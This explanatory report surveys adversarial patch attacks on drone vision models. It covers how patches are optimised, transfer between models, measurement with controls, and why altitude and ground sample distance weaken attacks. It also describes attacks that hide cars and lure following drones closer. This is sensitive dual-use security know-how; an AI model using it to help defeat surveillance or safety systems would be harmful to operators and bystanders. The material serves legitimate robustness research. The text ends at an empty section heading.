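# Adversarial attacks on drone vision: the effects of altitude, viewing angle and light

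## How a drone sees and how a pattern can mislead it

An adversarial attack on drone vision changes what the drone's camera photographs so that the software reading the images fails. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a bounded pattern computed against a vision model to make the model err when the pattern appears in the scene. The software can miss a parked car with such a pattern on its roof, even though a person looking at the same picture spots the car at once. Szegedy and colleagues discovered the underlying weakness in 2013, when they found that noise too faint for the eye to see could make a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, misclassify an image, as Chen and Chu (2024) recount in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*. Drones now use such networks to find objects, follow them and navigate.

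### From the lens to the flight controller

To capture a frame, the camera exposes its sensor to light for a fraction of a second and converts the resulting charge into red, green and blue values for each pixel. The software then usually shrinks the frame, because many vision models take images of a fixed size and small drones have limited computing power. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, padded each image to a square and scaled it to 256 × 256 pixels before their model processed it. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which removes the finest detail of both cars and patches before the model receives the image.

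*Design and Structural Validation of a Micro-UAV with On-Board Dynamic Route Planning* (Ravikumar, Sundhar and Vijayakumar, 2025) describes a search-and-rescue drone that weighs less than two kilograms and runs its vision model on a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer. The model needs 48 milliseconds per frame, which allows about 20 frames a second. Software attaches a map position to each detection and passes it to a route planner. The drone flies back and forth over the search area along a fixed grid until the model detects something. It then visits the nearest detections in turn and resumes the grid. If the model misses a person, the drone raises no alarm and flies on to the next grid point, as it would over empty ground.

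Drones of this kind commonly divide the work between two computers. *ROSflight 2.0* (2025) describes an autopilot in which a flight control unit gathers sensor readings and drives the actuators, while a companion computer handles most of the autonomy. A safety pilot can fly the aircraft without the companion computer, and so can take over after a vision error if they notice it.

When a drone steers by camera, the output of the vision software becomes a command. In *GPS Denied IBVS-Based Navigation and Collision Avoidance of UAV* (2025), the companion computer tracks a visual marker and issues a desired velocity. The flight controller turns that velocity into an acceleration, and the acceleration into a tilt and a thrust. These control loops correct deviations from the commanded velocity, so they follow a command based on a misread image as they would any other. In *Securing (Vision-Based)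 Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri distinguish autonomous machines from ordinary image software by this link between perception and action. Perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so errors usually spread from one stage to the next.

Drones use several kinds of vision software. A detector draws a box around each object and gives it a confidence score; the search-and-rescue drone uses one to find victims. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as vehicle or road, to every pixel, which suits a drone that maps flooded streets. A tracker follows one chosen object from frame to frame. *Learning Approach to Efficient Vision-based Active Tracking of a Flying Target* (2025) distinguishes visual tracking, which only locates the target in the image, from active tracking, in which the drone also moves to keep the target in view.

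Visual odometry estimates a drone's own motion from how the camera image shifts between frames. *Computer Vision (Optical Flow, MoCap, VIO, Avoidance)*, a documentation page for the PX4 autopilot software, recommends visual-inertial odometry, which adds inertial sensors, for flights where global position is absent or unreliable. According to PX4's *Visual Inertial Odometry*, the companion computer reads the camera and sends the resulting estimates to the flight controller.

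When these systems fail, the detector misses an object, the segmentation model labels a car as road, the tracker drifts to the wrong object, and odometry reports movement that didn't happen. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists published attacks on detectors, trackers, segmentation models and estimators of image motion. Most research on patches seen from above concerns detectors.

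### How a patch lowers a score

Chen and Chu give the standard definition of an adversarial example. Given an image x with the correct label y and a model f, an altered image x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is below some small limit ε. With a patch, the change need not be faint, but it must stay within a bounded area. A printed patch changes the scene rather than the image file, so its pattern must still work after printing, daylight, the lens and resizing have altered it.

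What makes the calculation possible is that a vision model is a differentiable function. Pixel values go in and a score comes out, and a slight change to one pixel value changes the score slightly, by an amount that calculus supplies. These amounts together form the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's internal settings until its answers improve. An attacker leaves the settings alone and adjusts the pattern, each time in the direction that lowers the score. If s(p) is the score with pattern p in the scene and g is the gradient, then a small change d gives

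s(p + d) ≈ s(p) + g · d,

and a change that points against g makes the score fall. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the computation proceeds in many small steps and works out a fresh gradient after each.

In an invented example, a detector gives a car a confidence score of 0.90, and the software draws a box on the operator's screen around every object that scores at least 0.50. Two rounds of adjustments to the pattern lower the car's score to 0.75 and then to 0.55, but the box remains. A third round lowers the score to 0.45, and the box disappears. The third round lowers the score the least, but it is the only one with a visible effect because it takes the score below the threshold. The score is still half its original value. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would bring the box back, but would probably also cause more false alarms.

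Successful attacks in simulation are much the same. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, placed patches on rendered vehicles seen from above. Among the successful attacks they chose as examples, one vehicle's score fell from 0.904 to 0.424 and another's from 0.567 to 0.458. The second vehicle's score was already close to the threshold on the clean image, so a small drop was enough.

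The score the pattern has to lower depends on the task. Woo and Lee attacked a detector by lowering the highest objectness score in each image. An objectness score measures whether a given place contains any object. Shrestha and colleagues attacked a segmentation model by lowering the probability of the class "vehicle" at the pixels the vehicle occupies.

A usable patch has to work in future frames, so the calculation averages over many images and, with expectation over transformation, over many simulated views of the pattern. This averaging makes the patch much weaker. Shrestha and colleagues compared the two kinds of patch on 24 overhead views. With no limits on colour, a patch fitted to each frame separately erased 47.0 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the patch, while a patch made to serve all vehicles and views erased 6.5 per cent. Under the constraints that printing imposes, the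 figures were 26.2 and 3.0 per cent. A picture of a patch erasing far more than it covers therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the patch was fitted to that picture.

### What the attacker knows

The gradient method requires access to the model being attacked. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Usage varies, so the label alone is not a reliable guide to a test's assumptions. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies car detection from an elevated traffic camera, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who does not know the defences and "white-box" for one who can optimise the pattern against the defended model.

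NIST describes two routes for a black-box attacker. The first is to query the model repeatedly and use its outputs to estimate which changes help. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. Querying works better against an online service than against a drone overhead, which does not send its scores to the people below, though someone who buys the same product could query that copy. The second route, called transfer, is to compute the pattern against a substitute model and rely on it to work against the real one too.

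A patch computed against one model transfers erratically to others. Shrestha and colleagues computed a patch with white-box access to one segmentation model and one detector, then tried it on nine other models. The white-box segmentation model missed 12.7 per cent of the vehicles it had found before. Among the five other segmentation models trained on the same set of classes, the rate ranged from 1.7 to 76.8 per cent, though Shrestha and colleagues caution that the model at 76.8 per cent also behaved anomalously on clean images. According to research cited by NIST, the two main factors in transfer are the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute model used to compute the attack.

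White-box tests remain the norm because they estimate the worst case. Of the 29 attacks on visual perception in Li and colleagues' summary table, 20 assume white-box access. A high success rate in such a test measures how weak the model is, but not how likely an outsider is to exploit the weakness.

### Digital tests, physical tests and ordinary failures

In a digital test, software inserts the pattern into an existing image, so the same frame can be compared with and without it while nothing else changes. In a physical test, a camera photographs a real pattern, and clouds, shadows and small movements of the aircraft change the picture between shots. Woo and Lee therefore gave up on matching physical frames in pairs and compared average scores over all frames with the pattern and all frames without it.

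This report calls a test physical only if a real camera photographed a real pattern. Li and colleagues classify 14 of their 29 attacks as physical, but for four of these they list only data from a driving simulator or a game engine. Simulated tests are valuable because they allow exact control over height and angle, but they are not physical by this definition.

Vision models also fail without an attacker. A model loses accuracy on images unlike those it was trained on, and Woo and Lee note that aerial detectors are sensitive to shifts in viewpoint, scale, light and weather. In their digital tests, weather effects added by software cut the detector's accuracy from 56.22 to 34.15 per cent with no patch in the scene. Such a failure can look exactly like a successful attack, because in both cases the detector draws no box around the car. The difference is that a patch is computed against a model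 and produces its effect more often than an arbitrary pattern would. A single missed car is therefore not evidence of an attack, and a test has to establish how often the model would miss the car without one.

### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of objects found in the clean image that the model misses once the pattern is present. Objects that the model missed in the clean image are excluded because the pattern did not hide them. For detectors, Shrestha and colleagues count a vehicle as found if the detection's confidence is at least 0.50 and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. When a model finds nothing in the clean images, they report the rate as undefined rather than zero. This happened when a segmentation model that takes its class as a text prompt was given "a vehicle seen from above" and found none of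 the test vehicles.

The other common measure is mean average precision (mAP), which was used for the weather accuracy figures above. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision. Average precision summarises that trade-off over all thresholds for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over the classes. A lower mAP under attack indicates a stronger attack, but mAP also falls when boxes sit slightly off their objects or when false boxes appear, so it does not measure how many vehicles the detector missed. For that reason, Woo and Lee also report the drop in objectness.

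Neither measure separates the effect of a patch's design from the effect of covering part of the car. A control pattern, which is an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place, can separate them. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 vehicles in clean images and misses 50 of them once each carries a patch, giving an attack success rate of 0.05. If it also misses 40 when the vehicles carry a control pattern, the control rate is 0.04, and the design accounts for 0.01, or ten vehicles in a thousand. But treating the two runs as independent samples gives a standard error of about 0.009 for the difference, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Repeated views of the same few vehicles add to the uncertainty because they are not independent observations. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, evaluated 2,534 views of only three vehicles.

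Their measured figures are close to the invented ones. Against one detector, FCOS, the patch with printable colours reached a raw rate of 0.053 and the control pattern reached 0.049, so the design added 0.004. Across the four detectors, the control pattern alone accounts for between about a third and nine tenths of the raw rate.

Woo and Lee's results should be read the same way. On the car roof, a random pattern lowered mAP from 56.22 to 20.01 per cent, and the optimised patch lowered it to 5.98 per cent. The random pattern alone therefore produced 72 per cent of the total fall. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised design, rather than the covering itself, causes most of the damage. Their objectness scores support this, since the optimised patch cut them by 72.59 per cent and the random one by 29.06 per cent, but the mAP figures for the roof suggest the opposite.

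How much of a patch's effect seems to come from its design also depends on the choice of control. Against their white-box segmentation model, Shrestha and colleagues report a rate of 0.127 for the printable patch and 0.001 for their control, an ordinary unoptimised decal. In a separate test on the same model, a plain grey square of the same size reached 0.082. The patch's rate is therefore 0.126 higher than the decal's but only 0.045 higher than the square's.

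## Why drones are exposed differently from cars and fixed cameras

According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), researchers had until then demonstrated physical attacks mostly at short range, against cameras such as those on self-driving cars or security systems. A drone runs similar networks on very different images, with less equipment to check them, and may use the results to steer. Some of these differences help the attacker, some help the defender, and several help both.

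### Small objects and visible roofs

VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone photographs, has 343,204 labelled objects in its 6,471 training images. According to *HDMamba-YOLO* (2026), 60 per cent of these objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. In COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, about 30 per cent are that small, according to *Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (2022). People are especially hard to make out. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that VisDrone's drones flew at 30 to 100 metres and that most of the people in the images measure between 2 and 32 pixels.

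A small object gives a detector little evidence, so its score may be close to the detection threshold even before an attacker adds a pattern. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, that nearby objects are harder to distort with lasers and strong light because they fill more pixels and show more detail. But distance also shrinks the attacker's pattern. In the images that Shrestha and colleagues used to set their limits on detail, one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a patch two metres wide spans only about 36 pixels. The patch loses more detail as the drone climbs.

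Drone images are also crowded, with an average of 53 labelled objects in each VisDrone training image. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier work that found a single patch is less able to affect all the objects in such a scene, so an attacker can hope to hide one car but not every car in a car park.

A camera overhead sees a car's roof, which is nearly flat and stays in view whichever way the car is heading. The camera of a following car sees the rear, with its window, lights and curves. The roof is therefore easier to attack and is the usual place for a patch in aerial research, although the 2021 study also used patches on the ground around the car. However, the roof limits the patch's size. Shrestha and colleagues require a patch to fit on one panel without overhanging it. On a truck, the cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed are separate surfaces, so a digital patch that spans all three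 could not be attached to a real truck. Trees and bridges can also hide a roof, and *ARMOR* excludes partly hidden cars and patches from its evaluation.

A person on foot has no comparable surface. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of drones that follow people, points out that a printed sheet of paper is barely visible from the air. The researchers put their pattern on an umbrella, which its holder can open and tilt towards the drone.

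### Views that change within one flight

A fixed camera sees a parked car from the same position, so a pattern that fools it once will probably keep working until the light changes or something blocks the view. A self-driving car approaches a road sign along a lane, so an attacker can predict roughly how the sign will grow and turn in the image. A drone can climb, circle and come back from the other side, but a printed pattern can't change to match each new view. Zhang and colleagues conclude that patch attacks are generally hard to control and sustain when the camera and the target are moving and far apart.

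Each new view also gives the drone another chance to find the object. Suppose a pattern hides a car in 90 per cent of frames and the outcome in each frame is independent. A drone that processes 20 frames a second would then have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, chance of missing the car throughout a one-second pass. The real figure would be higher, because neighbouring frames look almost the same, so misses cluster. Two frames from opposite sides of the car may therefore help the defender more than twenty from one side.

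A drone's changing viewpoint helps it detect an attack only if its software compares frames. Such software can flag a parked car that vanishes and reappears as the drone moves. Zhang and colleagues judge these checks most effective outdoors, where there are many features to compare. An attacker can evade them by keeping the error consistent from frame to frame, as Xie and colleagues did against several published checks.

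### Weight, power and spare sensors

Self-driving cars need to know their position to within a lane, so they rely heavily on sensor fusion, which combines cameras with other sensors such as lidar (laser ranging) and radar. If a pattern hides an obstacle from the camera, the lidar may still detect it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes small drones, which it defines as aircraft under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), as much less protected. Many low-cost drones carry only colour cameras. Running several vision models side by side would expose some errors, but onboard processors can't do this within the drones' weight and power limits.

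These limits favour the attacker, who can compute a pattern on any machine and take as long as needed. A fixed camera may also lack a second kind of sensor, but it can draw mains power and send its images to a larger computer. A drone can also send images to the ground, but it then depends on a radio link that someone can jam.

It is uncertain how much a car's extra sensors protect it from these attacks. Zhang and colleagues tabulated 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which only four had been evaluated against a system with sensor fusion. The results for the other 55 may overstate the danger to a car with several types of sensor. They are a better guide to the danger to a drone with one camera, provided the attack still works when the camera is in the air.

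Drones also depend on satellite navigation, whose signals are so weak at ground level that a modest jammer can drown them out over a wide area. A drone can then estimate its movement from inertial sensors, but errors build up within seconds or minutes. Visual odometry can take over, but the camera then becomes the drone's main source of position, with little else to check it against. Cars can also fall back on wheel sensors and detailed maps, and fixed cameras don't need to navigate.

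However, few drones may be exposed in this way. According to Sharifi and colleagues, most small commercial drones either navigate by satellite alone or lack sensors good enough for a long flight without it. When they lose the signal, they hover, try to return home or land. An attacker can therefore stop such a drone with a jammer and doesn't need an adversarial pattern. On drones that do have visual navigation, the camera also helps the defender, because software can detect false satellite signals by comparing the satellite position with the motion estimated from the camera's images.

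### From a wrong picture to a wrong movement

When a fixed camera misses a person, an alarm fails to sound or a record is incomplete. Li and colleagues put sensing-only devices in the innermost layer of their scheme, where an attacker can attack only perception. Cars and drones also plan and move. According to Sharifi and colleagues, a false identification could, for example, make a drone take the wrong avoiding action, deliver a parcel to the wrong place or land unsafely.

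A drone with a vision error usually stays stable in the air, even if it flies to the wrong place. Its fastest control loops keep it level using inertial sensors, which a patch on a roof doesn't affect. In the PX4 autopilot, these loops make around 400 corrections a second. A car that detects a fault can often brake and wait, but a hovering drone keeps using its battery and may still be within someone's reach.

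Zhang and colleagues also warn against assuming that a detector failure will cause physical harm. A false or missing object can cause hard braking or a collision only if it is close to the vehicle's path. Most cars that a drone photographs from 60 metres up are far from its path, so hiding one affects the operator's information but not the flight. An attacker has more to gain from changing the drone's movement, but this is possible only when the vision output controls that movement.

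### Hiding, false identification and steering

Most aerial attacks aim to hide something. In *ARMOR*, for example, the attacker puts a pattern on the roof of their own car so that a detector misses it. How long the car must stay hidden depends on how the operator uses the images. If the operator counts cars in a single photograph, one miss is enough. A tracker can keep following an object through occasional misses, so the attacker must sustain the error over consecutive frames. Even then, a person who looks at the video may see the car and its strange pattern.

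False identification means making the software report an object that isn't there or give a real one the wrong label. *α³-SecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for drones controlled by language models, lists patches that create objects, patches that hide them, and, as a separate threat, phantom obstacles. To cause a false identification, a pattern must raise a score rather than lower it as a hiding patch does, and for a wrong label it must raise the score of a particular class. A phantom obstacle must also last for several frames before a planner treats it as real.

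An attacker may need less precision to make a system mislabel an object than to make it miss the object entirely. In an experiment on recorded road scenes, Zhang and colleagues switched a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and discarded the car's track, along with its history of movement. Because they inserted the wrong label directly into the software, the experiment doesn't show how easily a printed pattern could cause such an error.

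An attack that steers a drone must meet the most conditions. The drone must use its vision output to decide where to fly, the pattern must stay in view, and the error must keep pushing the drone in a useful direction as its movement changes the picture. A drone that follows a person meets the first condition. Such drones commonly estimate distance from the size of the box the tracker draws around the person, so Xie and colleagues designed patterns that shrink the box. The drone responds as if the person had moved away and flies closer, until someone can catch it with a net or knock it down. The researchers mainly considered drones following within 20 metres, the typical range for consumer models. At that distance the pattern fills many pixels, and it fills more as the drone approaches, whereas a patch on a car roof has to work at whatever height the drone's operator chooses.

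Steering a car over a long route takes more elaborate equipment. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a lead car, watched the following car through a rear camera and changed the pattern to correct its course. In simulation, they brought the following car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The road helps because it keeps one car behind the other. A drone doesn't have to follow a lane, and a printed pattern cannot adjust to the drone's movements.

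Whether fooling a drone's detector counts as a security failure depends on whose side you take. For an operator searching for smugglers, missing a person is a failure. But Xie and colleagues note that while US police use drones that follow a target, stalkers can use them too, and the "attacker" may be protecting their privacy and safety. A better detector would help stalkers as well as police, so it wouldn't resolve this conflict.

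### Do patterns persist across missions and fleets?

According to Sharifi and colleagues, physical attacks "persist across missions without requiring system access and scale to entire fleets" once someone places them where the drones operate. They cite no study for this claim, which is plausible for some fleets but depends on several assumptions.

A pattern keeps working only if it stays in place and keeps its colours. A patch on a parked car is gone once the car drives away, and Sharifi and colleagues list material degradation among the field conditions that laboratory tests fail to reproduce. Later flights must also pass the pattern at heights and angles where it works. A delivery drone on a regular route might do that every day, while a search drone may never return to the same street. The operator must also keep using a vulnerable model. A software update could end the effect, unless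 the new model has the same weakness.

An attacker can place an adversarial pattern without breaking into the drone, but computing the pattern requires access to the drone's vision model, unless a pattern computed on another model also works on it. The attacker might get the model from a drone of the same type, which Xie and colleagues consider feasible to buy and reverse-engineer.

One pattern can fool a whole fleet only if the drones share a vision model or the pattern also works on other models. One operator's drones may well share a model, but patterns transfer unreliably between models. Xie and colleagues scored their umbrella patterns by how often the tracker's box shrank onto the umbrella, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Their strongest design scored 53.6 per cent on the trackers it was computed for and 4.0 per cent on others, while a simpler design scored 33.9 and 13.1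 per cent. One umbrella of the simpler design still worked on three commercial drones from two manufacturers, even though the researchers couldn't inspect the drones' software. Its pattern resembles a standing person, which may be why it worked so widely, since a tracker built to follow people should respond to that shape whatever its internals. The other umbrellas failed on the commercial drones.

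Each condition an attack depends on also lowers its overall success rate. In a hypothetical fleet, a pattern hides a car on 60 per cent of passes when the model, height and angle all suit it. If half the passes have a suitable height and angle and a third of the drones run a vulnerable model, the pattern succeeds on 0.6 × 0.5 × ⅓, or 10 per cent, of all passes. If every drone ran the same vulnerable model and flew one fixed route at a suitable height and angle, the figure would be 60 per cent.

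Sharifi and colleagues add that motion blur and perspective distortion make physical attacks more effective. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that movement and distance make the effect of static patches harder to sustain. Blur also smears the adversarial pattern. To show that blur strengthens the attack, a study would have to compare that pattern with a control pattern under the same blur.

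Fixed cameras and robotaxis can also view the same pattern repeatedly. A fixed camera does this more consistently than any aircraft, and robotaxis can share software and drive the same streets daily. In drone fleets too, identical models tend to make identical mistakes. If one drone misses a car because of a pattern, sending a second drone of the same type along the same path provides little independent evidence. A different model or a different angle would provide more. A pattern that stays in place for weeks also gives the operator weeks to notice that something is wrong at that spot.

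## How altitude changes an attack's success

In most tests, adversarial patches lose much of their effect as the drone climbs. A camera at 60 metres records a car with a quarter of the pixels it would use at 30 metres. A patch on the car's roof shrinks in proportion, so it still covers the same share of the roof, but much less of its detail reaches the vision model. The decline in effect isn't always smooth, and it begins at different heights in different experiments.

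### From metres to pixels

Ground sample distance, the length on the ground that one image pixel covers, turns altitude into image detail. For a camera that looks straight down, it follows from two similar triangles that meet at the lens. The large one reaches down to the ground, so its height is the altitude H. The small one reaches back to the sensor, and its height is the focal length f. An object of length L on the ground therefore spans

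L_px = fL / H

pixels in the image. Setting L_px to 1 and solving for L gives the ground sample distance:

g = H / f.

Here f is the focal length in pixels, which is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one sensor pixel. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a camera with a focal length of 3.43 millimetres and pixels 4.82 micrometres wide, so f is about 711. That is within 5 per cent of the equivalent focal length published for the DJI Phantom 4, a common consumer drone. At an altitude of 30 metres, g is 30/711 metres, or 4.2 centimetres, so a patch two metres wide spans 47 pixels.

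| Altitude | Ground sample distance | Width of a 2 m patch | Shortest cycle the camera can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 4.2 cm | 47 pixels | 8.4 cm |
| 60 m | 8.4 cm | 24 pixels | 17 cm |
| 120 m | 17 cm | 12 pixels | 34 cm |

Doubling the altitude halves the patch's width in the image and quarters its area. The patch fills about 2,250 pixels at 30 metres and 140 at 120 metres.

Altitude is little help in predicting an attack's success unless the camera is also known. A lens with twice the focal length gives the same ground sample distance at 60 metres as the original lens gives at 30. Software can cancel that gain in detail by shrinking the frame before the model processes it. If a drone with the simulated camera shrank its 1,280-pixel-wide frames to 256 pixels, the input size Woo and Lee used, the two-metre patch would be only nine or ten pixels wide when it reached the model, even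 from 30 metres.

### Why fine detail disappears first

To record alternating light and dark stripes, a camera needs at least two pixels for each cycle, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. The shortest cycle it can record on the ground is therefore 2g, called the Nyquist limit and shown in the last column of the table.

Suppose a pattern has light and dark stripes five centimetres wide, so that one full cycle measures ten. At 30 metres the cycle is slightly longer than the 8.4-centimetre limit, and the camera records the stripes with reduced contrast. At 60 metres a single pixel averages parts of a light stripe and a dark one into something close to plain grey. A half-metre block of colour in the same pattern spans 12 pixels at 30 metres, 6 at 60 and 3 at 120, so it remains visible at all three heights. Real cameras lose detail at somewhat lower altitudes than the formula predicts,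 because the lens, haze and image compression all blur neighbouring pixels.

A digital patch can hold far more detail than a drone's camera can record. Shrestha and colleagues stored their two-metre patch as a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each less than eight millimetres wide. They designed it for a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres, at which one image pixel is about seven cells wide. They filtered out the finer detail during the calculation so that the patch's effect would not depend on texture the camera could not record.

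Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, describe the same loss at ground level, where a longer distance or a resized image mixes neighbouring colours and weakens the pattern. They showed patches on a screen held in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres. The patches generally affected a person detector less as the camera moved back, but some of the curves had large spikes, which Bagley and colleagues suspect were caused by the lighting and losses in the camera. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 comparison of defences, includes a similar test with printed patches, in which the detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance grew to 9 metres.

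Higher altitude also has an effect that helps the attacker, because the vehicle appears smaller in the image. In Shrestha and colleagues' rendered images, the median vehicle filled 5,455 pixels at 20 metres and 694 at 60. A small car's detection score may already be close to the threshold, so a weak pattern could be enough to hide it. The sampling limit alone is not enough to determine which of the two effects is larger.

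### Three heights, three detectors

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) produced *EVD4UAV*, an early benchmark that sorts images by altitude. They flew a small DJI drone over roads, car parks and residential streets in California and Ohio with its camera pointing almost straight down. Their 6,284 images, taken at 50, 70 and 90 metres, contain 90,886 labelled vehicles.

Three detectors were trained on half of the images. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, YOLOv8 predicts all its boxes in one pass, and DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One patch was computed for each detector with white-box access and digitally pasted onto the centre of every vehicle's roof, so the results are for digital attacks. They are given as mean average precision (mAP), where a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true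 box is at least one half.

| Detector | Images | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | clean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| | random noise | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| | patch | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| DETR | clean | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | random noise | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| | patch | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| YOLOv8 | clean | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | random noise | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
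| | patch | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The attack weakens steadily with height against both Faster R-CNN and DETR. At 90 metres, DETR's accuracy is almost back to its clean level, while Faster R-CNN still loses nearly half of its clean accuracy. Clean accuracy barely changes between 50 and 90 metres, so in this benchmark the extra height removed most of the attack's effect on DETR with little loss in ordinary detection.

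The random-noise pattern lowered mAP by about 0.03 at most, and a plain cover by about 0.05, so nearly all of the patches' effect comes from their design. In Woo and Lee's digital test, by contrast, a random pattern on the roof caused most of the drop.

The patch worked best against YOLOv8 at 70 metres, which doesn't fit the simple account. This may be partly because of how Sun and colleagues resized their patches. They pasted patches 50, 40 and 30 pixels wide at 50, 70 and 90 metres respectively. With the same camera, a real patch that spans 50 pixels at 50 metres would span about 36 at 70 metres and 28 at 90. The patch used at 70 metres therefore represented a real patch 12 per cent wider than the one at 50 metres, with 25 per cent more area. The patch used at 90 metres represented one 8 per cent wider.

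The benchmark's other patches also point to something particular about the 70-metre test. Sun and colleagues tried five optimised patches on YOLOv8, and four lowered its mAP most at 70 metres. These four include the patches made for Faster R-CNN and DETR, and one made without any detector, using a model that matches images to text. A quirk of one pattern wouldn't produce the same dip with four patches, but the larger relative size of the patch could, as could the way YOLOv8 handles cars at the size they appear from that height.

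Sun and colleagues then repeated the attack with smaller copies of the YOLOv8 patch. YOLOv8's mAP at each patch width, in pixels, was as follows:

| Patch width | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 0.34 | – | – |
| 40 pixels | 0.35 | 0.10 | – |
| 30 pixels | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 20 pixels | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 pixels | – | – | 0.98 |

At 50 metres, shrinking the patch from 50 to 40 pixels made almost no difference, but shrinking it to 30 pixels removed most of the effect. At 20 pixels, the patch had no effect at either height tested. The effect therefore disappears within a fairly narrow range of sizes, rather than declining in proportion to the patch's size.

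Both the patch's detail and the share of the car it covers affect the results in this table. A patch 30 pixels wide was weaker at 50 metres than at 90, possibly because cars look larger from 50 metres and the patch covers much less of them. The effect of detail is clearer when the coverage is similar. A 50-pixel patch at 50 metres and a 30-pixel patch at 90 cover nearly the same share of the car, yet mAP was 0.34 with the first and 0.75 with the second. Photographing the same cars from one height at several resolutions would separate the two causes better.

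As the patches shrank, they lost their effect on other models before they lost it on the model they were made for. At full size and 50 metres, the YOLOv8 patch lowered DETR's mAP to 0.31, further than DETR's own patch did. The 40-pixel-wide copy left DETR at 0.93, close to its clean score, but was still very effective against YOLOv8. An attacker who has to rely on transfer may therefore need the drone to fly lower than an attacker who knows the model would.

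Software pasted the patches into finished photographs, without the blur that a lens and 90 metres of air would have added. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much a printed attack weakens as the drone climbs.

### A simulated climb from 20 to 60 metres

Shrestha and colleagues (2026) rendered a city in a game engine instead of using real photographs, which gave them exact control of the camera. They placed the camera around each of ten vehicles at nine altitudes from 20 to 60 metres, twelve nadir angles and eight compass directions, with small random shifts so that no two frames had exactly the same geometry. The camera was still for every frame, so the images contain no motion blur, and the weather was always clear.

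The two-metre patch was computed on seven of the vehicles, using only views from almost directly overhead, and tested on the other three, a box truck and two pickups. The two white-box models were SegFormer-B0, a small segmentation model, and RetinaNet, a detector. The other nine models were six segmentation models and three detectors.

For the altitude results they used only near-overhead views, because the patch also weakens with viewing angle and the two effects would otherwise mix. Against SegFormer-B0, the patch with printable colours had these success rates:

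| Altitude | Views in which the model found the clean vehicle | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 0.691 |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 0.182 |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 0.067 |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 0.036 |

The patch succeeded in 47 of 68 views in the lowest altitude range and 2 of 55 in the highest. The control decal's success rate stayed near zero at every height, so the presence of a decal of the same size doesn't explain the decline. A plain grey square might explain a little more of it, since it succeeded much more often than the decal over the whole test set, but Shrestha and colleagues don't plot the square's results against altitude.

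The researchers consider the decline consistent with the sampling limit. That limit fits the fact that success falls with altitude better than it fits the heights at which it falls. With this camera, a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres corresponds to an altitude of about 40 metres, and they had already filtered the patch for that distance. The camera should therefore still record most of the patch's detail up to 40 metres. Yet the success rate had already fallen from 0.691 to 0.182 in the range just below that height.

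Something else must contribute to this first drop. One possible cause is the model itself, since vision networks reduce the image's resolution further as they process it, which makes the limit on detail coarser inside the network than in the camera. Another is the threshold that defines success, which can turn a gradual loss of detail into a steep drop in the success rate. The model counts as having missed a vehicle when the overlap between its predicted region and the true one is less than half of their combined area. If a patch brings the overlap for most vehicles just below that threshold at 25 metres, a slightly weaker effect at 35 metres would leave most of them detected.

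The number of vehicles matters more here than the number of views. With only three vehicles, one unusual shape, such as the box truck, can shift the whole curve. SegFormer-B0 tended to miss much of the truck's featureless body even in clean images, and almost any object on the roof helped the model recognise it as a vehicle. A grey square improved the model's outline of the truck in 96 per cent of views. The patch also improved the outline on average, but by less than the unoptimised decal did. Shrestha and colleagues' uncertainty band was widest in the lowest altitude range, where the three vehicles differed most. The drop between the lowest and highest ranges is large, but three vehicles are too few to treat 0.691 as a typical rate for vehicles seen from 25 metres.

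### No such curve for detectors

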